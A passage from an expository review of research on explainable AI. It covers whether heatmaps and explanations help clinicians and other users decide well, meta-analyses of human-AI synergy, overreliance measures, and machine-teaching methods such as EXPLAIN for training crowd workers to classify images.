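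In the 2026 survey *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency doctors and general practitioners checked 20 X-rays for a collapsed lung, then saw the same images with the software's annotations and decided whether to order a CT scan. The software changed which cases they chose for CT but did not reduce their overall use of it. Because the doctors saw the software's verdict and its markings at the same time, the survey cannot separate the effects of the two.

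### Whether medicine should ask for explanations at all

Before any of these experiments, some ethicists and researchers had argued that medicine should focus more on testing models than on explaining them. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors used these drugs because they worked. London also doubts that doctors' own decisions are as explicable as people think. On this view, a hospital should care more about whether a model has proved accurate for the task at hand than about how it works internally.

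*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues more narrowly that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, users often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so they rely on intuition. Explanations may still help people who examine a model's behaviour over many cases. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, likewise recommends using them to audit and monitor systems.

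Another group of critics, Babic and colleagues (2021), worry about false confidence. They call what people gain from a post-hoc explanation "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. For high-stakes medical uses, they would rely on well-designed clinical trials instead, according to *The AI/ML Wars* (2022).

The experiment with biased models supports these critics on one point. Clinicians looking at single heatmaps did not reliably detect a fault that a simple test would have exposed. Running the pneumonia model on a group of patients over 80 without pneumonia would have shown that it gave all of them high scores. Jabbour also called for careful validation to find biased behaviour before hospitals use a model.

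But validation finds only the faults that the test data can reveal. A model that relies on pacemakers to detect heart failure may pass every test at the hospital that supplied its training data, because the two also go together in that hospital's test data, and then fail elsewhere. Good average performance can also hide errors in a small group of patients. Unlike a pill, a diagnostic model affects patients only through the clinicians who read its output, so a proper trial has to test how they use it.

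Cinà and colleagues reply to the critics more directly. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but think medicine can use both. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can go out of date quickly. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the critics' comparison of models with drugs. Medicine tolerates some things it cannot explain, but that does not make the lack of explanation desirable. A diagnostic model may also be more like an X-ray machine than like aspirin. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator must understand how the machine can fail.

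Their reply to Ghassemi and colleagues depends on the type of data, because an entry in a patient's record has meaning on its own, while a pixel does not. If an explanation lists body mass index and glucose as the main reasons for a score, a doctor can consider whether those reasons make sense for this patient. Jabbour and colleagues tested only heatmaps, so their results are not evidence against this kind of explanation, but they are a reason to run a similar trial before assuming it works.

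Accuracy figures also don't show when a particular patient is an exception. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) reports that the Michigan team's model focused on pacemakers when predicting heart failure. A doctor who knows this has good reason to discount the score of a patient whose pacemaker has nothing to do with heart failure. This is the strongest case for giving clinicians reasons, but the useful information here is a general warning about the model. Its developers can discover the problem and put it into words, so every doctor doesn't have to find it in a heatmap.

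Doctors must also answer for what they decide. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with a model, and can make clinicians and models more accurate together. But the justification is only as good as the explanation's connection with the disease. A doctor who prescribed antibiotics because the model had highlighted a patient's collarbones could accurately explain the model's score but would have no medical reason for the prescription. Even a heatmap that highlights the lungs does not provide the more demanding kind of explanation that London describes, which justifies a recommendation by the known causes and principles of the field.

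Cinà and colleagues prefer a simple, readable model wherever one is accurate enough, as Rudin does for high-stakes decisions in general. Where none is available, the need for explanation may depend on who makes the final decision. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who checks a model's suggestion against the examination and laboratory results can give reasons that don't depend on the model. The clinicians in the Michigan survey also had that information, but a biased score still led many of them to the wrong answer.

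## When explanations help decisions, across 106 pooled experiments

The experiment with biased models was too imprecise to show whether heatmaps gave clinicians a small benefit or none. A meta-analysis can give a firmer answer by combining many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks included classifying images, spotting fake reviews and writing code. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the model did alone, and the two did together.

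### Measuring synergy

H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of people alone, a model alone and the two together. Synergy requires the combination to outperform both people and the model alone (HAI > max(H, AI)). Human augmentation is a weaker standard that requires it only to outperform people alone (HAI > H).

In one of the pooled experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time on their own, the model was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its predictions were right 69% of the time. This is augmentation without synergy, since the model alone was more accurate. When the same researchers used the same procedure with pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the model scored 73%, and together they scored 90%, which is synergy.

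Some experiments measure accuracy and others measure errors in dollars or minutes, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation for hotel reviews were 10 percentage points, g would be (69 − 73) / 10 = −0.4 for synergy and (69 − 55) / 10 = 1.4 for augmentation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

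The 106 experiments gave 370 effect sizes (g) because many tested several tools or used several measures. The table shows the averages, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Compared with the better of the two | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Model better than people | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
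| People better than model | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

On average, people working with a model did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or model, did better alone. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which would be 2.3 points if the standard deviation were 10 points. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting such gains. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

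Synergy did appear where people were better at the task than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the model.

A lack of synergy doesn't always mean that an organisation should let the model decide alone. The law may require a human decision, or people may prevent rare but very serious mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation a suitable standard in such cases. If a doctor must make the diagnosis, for example, the hospital mainly needs to know whether the doctor does better with the model than without it.

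### Little difference with or without explanations

Experiments with explanations had almost the same results as experiments without them, as the last two rows of the table show. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to study other things, such as how to divide a task between people and models. But the two rows come from largely different experiments, so the comparison could hide a real benefit if, for example, researchers tended to add explanations when a task was hard.

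A sounder comparison is between people who do the same task in the same experiment, only some of whom receive explanations. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found 11 such comparisons in six papers, with 999 participants. Adding an explanation to a prediction improved accuracy by an average of g = 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Two of the 11 comparisons involved confidence ratings, which give the model's confidence in a prediction but not the reasons for it.

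Individual results varied widely. In one experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw only the model's predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who also saw rules explaining the predictions. The standard deviation was about 7 points, so g was −0.55. In another experiment, participants chose insulin doses. Those who saw explanations based on examples were right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the model's advice. That gives a g of 1.36, but only 15 people saw the examples. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74.

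In the pooled experiments, people with explained predictions also did much better than people with no model (g = 0.59). The other comparison suggests that most of this benefit comes from the predictions, so a software company that quoted the figure as the benefit of explanations would probably be overstating it.

The evidence on generative AI, which produces text or images, is somewhat more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Synergy was again negative on average (g = −0.35), but people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This may be because a language model's explanation can include facts about the task that a heatmap cannot show, but the result again comes from comparing different experiments, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. They checked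 the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### Explanations with and without feedback

People often learn how far to trust advice by finding out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most of the pooled experiments gave participants no chance to do this. They checked the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis for outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answers as they worked. Only 10 included it. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without feedback. The apartment experiments were similar, since participants learned the actual prices only during practice.

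Berger and colleagues then recalculated synergy for experiments with and without feedback. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true average under their statistical model's assumptions.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

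Feedback would plausibly make explanations more useful, because someone who sees highlighted words and then learns the correct answer can discover which highlights tend to accompany mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Its users would need feedback to work out what the highlighted punctuation meant.

The results are consistent with this idea but fall well short of proving it. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so it is uncertain whether there was any synergy in those experiments. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a 97% probability that it is positive. But they count only 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback, against 148 with explanations alone. The total of 172 is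 also higher than the 142 effect sizes with explanations counted in the original meta-analysis.

No experiment randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or more careful participants. Berger and colleagues checked whether 12 other study features, taken one at a time, could account for the pattern. The direction of the effect stayed the same each time, but unrecorded features could still explain it.

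Two of the 10 papers with feedback also show why the explanations may not be what helped. In the study of reoffending described above, explanations if anything lowered accuracy, even though participants received feedback. Bansal and colleagues (2021) used product reviews and questions from a law school admission test. According to Schemmer and colleagues, participants in that study who saw explanations did better than either people or the model alone, but no better than participants who saw only the model's confidence. The study therefore found synergy but did not show that explanations caused it.

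On the other hand, the true benefit of feedback could be larger than these figures, because most of the studies averaged performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned much. To settle this, researchers would need to vary explanations and feedback separately in one experiment and measure performance late in the session. Berger and colleagues also call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

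Even if feedback works, some workplaces cannot provide much of it. A radiologist may learn within days whether a patient had pneumonia, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Whether people can check the answer, and whether it is worth it

Without feedback, a person has to judge each prediction as it comes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the prediction, and that describing the model's reasoning isn't enough. Suppose a model answers a question about a long contract and highlights the clause that contains the answer. The reader can check the clause in seconds without knowing how the model found it.

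Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation can let someone verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet. This difficulty would account for both the small average benefit that Schemmer and colleagues found and the poor results in the study of reoffending.

Taken strictly, though, their rule excludes explanations that offer only a reason for doubt. The loan officer who remembers that the local employer paid wages late cannot verify that the applicant will repay, but the attributions give the officer a reason to question the refusal. The rule works better if "verify" includes finding partial evidence for or against the prediction.

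Even when people can check a prediction, they may not bother. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people weigh the effort of thinking about a task against the benefits. They can accept the prediction without thinking, do the task themselves, or check the prediction, perhaps with help from the explanation. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no new reason to check, and overreliance should stay the same. Explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task, as the highlighted clause does by saving people from reading the whole contract.

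This account could explain many disappointing results, since participants often have little to gain from checking. According to Berger and colleagues, only 141 of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments known to have paid people for good performance. Another 88 came from experiments without such an incentive, and the rest came from papers that did not give this information.

A tutoring experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, shows that explanations can have serious drawbacks. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants made some judgments alone and others with a verdict from the language model GPT-4, which was right in 80% of cases. Sometimes GPT-4 also highlighted parts of the praise, explained its verdict in writing, or did both.

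Participants spent about 7 seconds on each case without GPT-4, 6 to 7 seconds with only its verdict, and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation as well. Using the explanation therefore seems to have taken longer than doing the task alone. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and both groups that saw GPT-4's verdicts stayed below the 80% they could have reached by always following them.

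The written explanations also increased overreliance. When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict and 75% of the time if they also saw its written reasons. Among crowd workers, the figure rose from 76% to 80%. Under the cost account, we would expect no change here, so something else must have contributed. A fluent argument for the wrong answer may have persuaded people. The highlights, which contained no argument, had no significant effect on overreliance.

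### Making people answer first

A designer can also keep the explanation and change when people see the model's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. One of these makes people commit to an answer before they see the model's. They can then compare the prediction with their own answer, and may notice a disagreement they would otherwise have missed.

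Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one that led to more mistakes. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs, had a similar result. Schemmer and colleagues report that participants recognised wrong predictions better when the explanation used examples, but preferred and trusted explanations based on rules.

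Cognitive forcing most helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Others had the same inconvenience for less benefit. Answering first also takes time, so it suits a loan officer with a few difficult applications better than someone labeling thousands of images.

Vaccaro and colleagues point to a more radical change, dividing the work between people and models. In one of the few experiments that tried this, a model classified the images it was predicted to classify better than a person would, and people classified the rest. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. People didn't have to decide whether to trust a prediction, so they didn't need an explanation to help them. The three experiments with a fixed division of labour averaged g = 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

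### How to count overreliance

Researchers also disagree about how to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure whether people followed a model only when they should. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts how often people give a wrong answer after wrong advice. That count can include mistakes that people would have made without the advice. In the tutoring experiment, tutors working alone erred on 52% of the cases that GPT-4 misjudged. Tutors who saw its wrong verdict erred on 66%, which the researchers report as overreliance, but the verdict added only about 14 points to the error rate.

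Another ten studies recorded people's answers before and after the advice. They calculated two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the model was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person kept the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the model was wrong.

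Suppose two loan officers each see ten wrong predictions from a model and end up with six wrong answers. The first officer already had those six wrong before seeing the predictions, while the second had all ten right and changed six. On the traditional view, both have an overreliance rate of 60%. Relative self-reliance, the share of initially right answers that an officer kept, is 4 out of 4 for the first and 4 out of 10 for the second, because the predictions misled only the second.

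The remaining two studies used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the model's influence on people's decisions was helpful or harmful.

All these measures are used to judge decisions by their outcomes, which Fok and Weld distinguish from judging the strategy behind them. A person who is right 60% of the time may sensibly follow a model that is right 90% of the time, even though this means accepting some wrong answers. Each of those answers counts as overreliance when judged by outcome, but following the model was still a good strategy unless the person had some way to tell that the prediction was less likely to be right than usual.

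Recording people's first answers also makes them commit before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used this procedure at least once. If answering first reduces overreliance, these studies may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in workplaces where the prediction is on the screen from the start.

Cognitive forcing and showing people a second opinion were among the interventions that helped in the reviewed studies. Explanations based on examples or features had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. However, the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, and about half of the papers acknowledged that their participants lacked relevant expertise or had little at stake. These studies may therefore underestimate how much such explanations can help experts.

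## Teaching crowd workers to recognise butterflies and eye disease

In most of the experiments on decisions, people could consult the model for every case. In machine teaching, the help stops after a training period, and the aim is for people to do well on their own afterwards. One reason to train people this way is to get better labels from crowd workers, who supply many of the large numbers of labelled images that image-recognition models need. Some of those labels require skills few people have, such as telling a Viceroy butterfly from a Monarch or spotting fluid beneath a retina.

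Researchers usually deal with poor labels after collecting them, by combining several workers' answers for each image or by including questions with known answers to identify reliable workers. Neither method helps much if hardly anyone knows the answer. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, proposed teaching the workers instead. Experts label a small set of images, a program trains workers on a selection of them, and the workers then label the remaining images.

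### A learner who changes rules after a mistake

To choose good teaching images, the program needs a model of how people learn. Older theories assumed that learners immediately discard every rule that an example contradicts. Singla and colleagues assumed a less perfect learner, who holds one rule at a time and keeps it as long as it gives the right answers. After a mistake, the learner picks a rule at random, favouring those that fit the images seen so far.

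Suppose someone is learning to tell Viceroys from Monarchs. What really separates them is a black line across the Viceroy's wing, but the learner might also think that Viceroys are the small ones or the dark ones. These three hypotheses start with equal weights of 0.333. Each hypothesis h gives an image x a score h(x), which is positive for Viceroy and negative for Monarch, and further from zero when the hypothesis is more confident. The correct label y is +1 for a Viceroy and −1 for a Monarch. When a hypothesis gets an image wrong, its weight is multiplied by

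P(y|h,x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a h(x) y))

The number a controls how strongly the learner turns against hypotheses that fail. Hypotheses that got the image right keep their full weight.

Now the program shows a large, dark Viceroy, and the size rule wrongly gives it a score of −2. With a = 0.5, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27, so the size rule keeps about 27% of its weight, which falls from 0.333 to 0.090. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the size rule a probability of 12% and the other two 44% each. With a = 2, the size rule would have kept less than 2% of its weight. An infinitely large a gives the perfect learner of the older theories.

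The program picks images that leave as little weight as possible on bad rules. Suppose the size rule misclassifies 40% of the teaching images, the darkness rule 30% and the line rule none. The expected error, which is the sum of each rule's weight times its error rate, starts at 0.233. The large, dark Viceroy would reduce it to 0.333 × 0.3 + 0.090 × 0.4 = 0.136. A large, pale Viceroy, which both bad rules get wrong by a score of 2, would reduce it to 0.090 × 0.7 = 0.063. The program therefore picks the pale one, updates the weights and repeats.

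This method is greedy, meaning it picks the best next image at each step without optimising the whole sequence. Singla and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of images is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. But they proved that their greedy method, which uses the weights before rescaling, needs at most a logarithmic factor more images than the smallest set that meets a somewhat stricter target.

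The researchers called the algorithm STRICT and tested it on invented insects with 780 workers, on butterflies and moths with 300, and on an endangered woodpecker with 520. For the butterflies and moths, they first asked 60 other workers to label 160 images, and used the answers to estimate which images looked alike to people and which rule each worker was following. In all three tasks, workers trained with STRICT classified new images significantly better than untrained workers. The advantage over training with random images was less certain, with p = 0.05 for the insects and p = 0.07 for the woodpecker.

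### Adapting to the learner's answers

STRICT shows every learner the same sequence of images, fixed in advance. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) made the next image depend on the learner's answers so far. Their program uses those answers to estimate how the learner would label similar images. It then picks the image that would most reduce the estimated errors on the rest if the learner labelled it correctly.

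The researchers tested adaptive teaching on images of butterflies, seabed animals, leaves and handwritten Chinese characters. Learners averaged 73% with adaptive teaching and 67% with random images (p = 0.014). When the program chose images in the same way but assumed that every answer would be correct, learners averaged 64%, which suggests that responding to mistakes was important.

Learners who repeatedly saw only the most typical image of each category did worst, at 58%. They did well during training because the same few images kept coming back, but struggled with the ordinary variation in the test. Adaptive teaching had no advantage over random images on the leaves. Each leaf category was a genus containing species that look different, and learners tended to concentrate on just one species.

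In both studies, learners received only the correct label as feedback, so someone who mistook a Viceroy for a Monarch still had to work out which part of the picture mattered.

### How EXPLAIN chooses images and adds heatmaps

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) added that information in an algorithm called EXPLAIN. After each answer, the learner sees the correct label and a heatmap that flashes on and off over the image. A method closely related to Grad-CAM produces the heatmaps from a neural network trained on the same set of images. They show which regions count towards the correct category, whatever the learner answered.

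EXPLAIN uses the same model of the learner as STRICT, with 100 hypotheses built from the network's features and a separate set of weights for each category. It also multiplies the expected error by two factors, each ranging from about 0.5 to about 1. The first is lower for clearer heatmaps, and the second is lower for more typical images. A heatmap counts as clear if it has low entropy, which here means that most pixels are either fully highlighted or not at all. An image counts as typical if it is close to others of its category in the network's features.

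In the butterfly example, suppose the large, dark Viceroy is typical and has a very clear heatmap. Its expected error would then fall from 0.136 to about 0.034. If the pale one is unusual and has a blurred heatmap, its expected error would stay close to 0.063. EXPLAIN would then pick the dark Viceroy, although STRICT would have picked the pale one.

Mac Aodha and colleagues' formula does not represent the benefit they describe, which is that a clear heatmap makes the learner more confident in rejecting wrong hypotheses. It multiplies the weight of every hypothesis, right or wrong, by the same two factors, so the factors cancel out when the weights are rescaled. The factors change only which image the program picks. To represent the benefit, a clear heatmap would have to reduce the weight of wrong hypotheses more than that of right ones. Under the formula as written, people learn exactly as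 much from a label alone as from a label with a heatmap, so only an experiment could show whether heatmaps help.

### Results on butterflies and eye scans

The experiment had about 40 crowd workers for each combination of task and teaching method. Each worker saw 20 teaching images, then 20 test images without feedback or heatmaps. The butterflies belonged to five species, including the Monarch, the Viceroy and the similar Queen. The eye scans were cross-sections of the retina that were normal or showed either macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) or fluid beneath the retina. The third task used three handwritten Chinese characters.

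| Teaching method | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, with heatmaps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| STRICT, labels only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN, with heatmaps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| Guessing | 20% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On the eye scans, heatmaps raised accuracy by 11.5 points when the images were chosen at random, and using EXPLAIN to choose them added almost 10 more. The test had no heatmaps, so these learners must have learned something they could apply without them. STRICT's learners, who saw no heatmaps, did about as well as those who saw random images with heatmaps, so the choice of images also helped on its own.

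The gain on butterflies was only about three points. Even if all the workers had the same ability, luck on the 20 test questions would produce a standard error of about 2.4 points in this difference, so the gain may be due to chance. The eye scans were well aligned and had no distracting backgrounds, which made it easier to produce precise heatmaps. The butterfly photographs were taken in the wild and varied much more.

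The size of the gain on eye scans also depends on the comparison group's low score. Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022), in *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, gave 150 people 30 random eye scans with labels only, and the median learner then got 13 out of 15 test images right. One of the diseases was different, the training was longer, and the participants came from another platform, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But they show that people can sometimes learn to read eye scans well from labels alone.

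*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) sets a similar standard for machine explanations in general. People who studied an explanation must do better on new cases, without looking at it again, than people who learned without it. According to its subtitle, explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

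### Why EXPLAIN failed on Chinese characters

On the Chinese characters, learners taught with EXPLAIN did no better than those who saw random images with only labels. The heatmaps were probably not the main problem, since learners who saw them with random images scored 58.9%.

Mac Aodha and colleagues traced the failure partly to the fourth teaching image. It showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong. In the test, they did worse on the character for "grass", perhaps because this early example misled them. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected the whole group, whereas learners taught with random images each saw them in a different order.

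The researchers suspected that the network's features did not reflect well which characters look alike to people. They asked 51 crowd workers to group the images by appearance, without telling them which character each image showed. This produced 414,160 comparisons of the form "A looks more like B than like C", which they used to build a new set of features. They also replaced the automatic clarity scores with their own ratings, inspecting all 717 heatmaps and rating 589 good.

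They then tested 81 new learners, some with EXPLAIN and some with STRICT. EXPLAIN's learners now scored 65.4%, the best result for any method on this task. The repair introduced both new features and hand-scored heatmaps, so it is unclear how much each helped. STRICT used the new features without any heatmaps, and its score rose only from 51.9% to 53.1%, which suggests that the new features were not enough by themselves. The hand-scored heatmaps may have caused most of EXPLAIN's improvement, or the new features may have helped mainly by giving EXPLAIN a better measure of which images were typical.

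The repair also gave up much of the method's appeal, which was that it needed only images and labels. The new scores measured relevance as well as clarity, because the researchers rated a heatmap bad unless it clearly highlighted the strokes that distinguish the character. A sharp heatmap over an irrelevant stroke would have passed the automatic check, but the researchers would have rated it bad.

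### A teaching heatmap has to be right about the task

A learner will later classify images without the model, so the heatmap has to show the features that separate the categories. A heatmap that is faithful to the model does this only if the model relies on those features.

Suppose most of the Viceroys in a set of photographs are sitting on willow leaves, and the network has learned to detect the leaves. A faithful heatmap would highlight them, which would be very useful to a developer looking for faults but would teach a beginner that willow leaves mean Viceroy. The beginner might do well on test photographs from the same collection and then fail on Viceroys elsewhere. Heatmaps did not help clinicians notice biased models even though the clinicians knew some medicine, and a beginner has little knowledge to check a heatmap against.

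EXPLAIN has only limited protection against this. The labels are correct, and the researchers removed teaching images that even the best hypothesis misclassified. But a network can still classify an image correctly for the wrong reason, for example by detecting willow leaves.

*SCOUT* (2020) found that how well people learn depends on which region is highlighted. Learners trained on two species of bird, seeing only the highlighted parts of each picture. They reached 95% accuracy when the highlighted regions were those that distinguished the species, 77% when the whole picture was highlighted, and 60% when the regions were random. The random regions also hid useful parts of the birds, so the 60% doesn't show how badly a misleading heatmap would affect someone who can see the whole picture. The experiment adapted one from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), which highlighted a region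 in each of two birds and explained that if the first bird's region looked like the second's, the first bird would look more like the second species. These explanations also helped people learn.

People can pick up a model's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with advice from a biased AI system. Those who had received the advice kept making the system's errors after it stopped. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), notes that participants could do the task well without help and that the system's errors were noticeable. Warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they acquired. These studies used recommendations rather than heatmaps, but beginners learning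 an unfamiliar task would probably find their teacher's errors even harder to notice.

The same risk applies when a program changes the teaching images instead of highlighting them. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network to alter each image slightly so that its category became easier to recognise. For one species of moth, it enlarged the spots on the wings. Training began with easy, strongly altered images and became gradually harder until the images were unaltered. On new, unaltered images in four categories, accuracy rose from 47% to 60% for moths and from 38% to 47% for skin lesions, and training took about a fifth less time. The altered images alone accounted for most of the gain, with scores of 58% and 45%.

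Talbot and colleagues warn against using this method to train doctors yet. Most of the images showed pale skin, and melanoma looks different on darker skin. The program might therefore make every melanoma look more like one on pale skin, and doctors could learn to miss the disease in patients with darker skin. Strong alterations also made harmless moles into similar smooth blobs, which hid how much real moles vary.

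Sometimes nobody can check an explanation by hand, because even experts cannot say what separates the categories. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to turn a picture from one category into the other while changing as little else as possible. To turn a Monarch into a Viceroy, for example, the generator adds a line across the wing. They did the same with simulations of two types of black hole, though astronomers have no established description of how the two types differ visually. In their user studies, people who trained with these pairs classified images significantly better than people who trained with unpaired images. But the generator uses the average difference between the categories, so if Viceroys usually appeared with willow leaves, it might add the leaves along with the line.

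### Better models of human learners

The repair of EXPLAIN suggests that a teaching program should treat items as similar when its learners do. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 480 people in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*. A program and a learner each had the same items arranged on a grid, but the arrangements could differ. The program revealed the label of one item from each category, chosen to be informative in its own arrangement, and the learner labelled the rest.

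Learners generally did better when the arrangements were more alike. A program with 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8 led to results about as good as one with no errors and an alignment of 0.3. The researchers calculated the effect of the program's errors after the experiment, and the task was far simpler than reading eye scans, so these exact figures may not apply there. The general pattern fits the result with the Chinese characters, where the network had the right labels but seems to have chosen examples that confused people.

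Kondapaneni and colleagues tried to improve on the assumption that learners jump between fixed hypotheses. They trained neural networks to predict a person's next answer from the images, correct labels and answers so far. For butterflies and eye scans, these networks predicted new learners' answers better than models that ignored each person's history. For invented creatures called Greebles, which people found hard to learn, a simple model that assumed no learning did slightly better than the networks. Participants saw images chosen at random, so the study did not test whether better predictions lead to better teaching.

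A model of the learner can be trained without people's answers. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a model trained on about 10,000 category-learning problems generated by a language model. The researchers checked that these problems were statistically similar to real classification tasks, then compared the trained model with people, who find some kinds of category much harder to learn than others. If such a model predicts difficulty well, a teaching program could use it before the first learner arrives.

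*What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) studies how people choose examples when they teach new visual categories. It compares strategies that differ in how much they favour typical examples, diverse examples, or a set that represents the category as a whole. EXPLAIN rewards each image for being typical but has no separate reward for variety. That could be a problem for categories like the leaves that Johns and colleagues used, where a learner who sees only the most typical species may not recognise the others.

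## Crowd workers who label data and correct models

When a person teaches a model, an explanation can show them what it has learned so far. Without one, they see only which answers it gets right or wrong. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied how 100 crowd workers teach a model without explanations. Each worker took 30 photos of each of three household objects, such as bottles or cereal boxes, and a program retrained the last layer of an image network on them. The workers then tested the network on new photos and saw only the name it gave each object.

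Most workers varied their photos, for example by changing the angle or distance, which helps a network perform well in new conditions. A few believed that almost identical photos were best. Workers tried few difficult cases when testing, and most did not change their approach when they trained the network a second time. The study had no group that saw explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations would have made the workers better teachers.

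### Labelling the most uncertain cases

Labels cost money, so researchers try to train models with fewer of them. In active learning, a program repeatedly picks a case from a large unlabelled pool for a person to label, choosing the one that should improve the model most. According to *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020), programs usually estimate this improvement from how uncertain the model's prediction is and how well the case represents the rest of the data. If a model gives one person a 97% chance of having a high income and another a 51% chance, the program picks the second.

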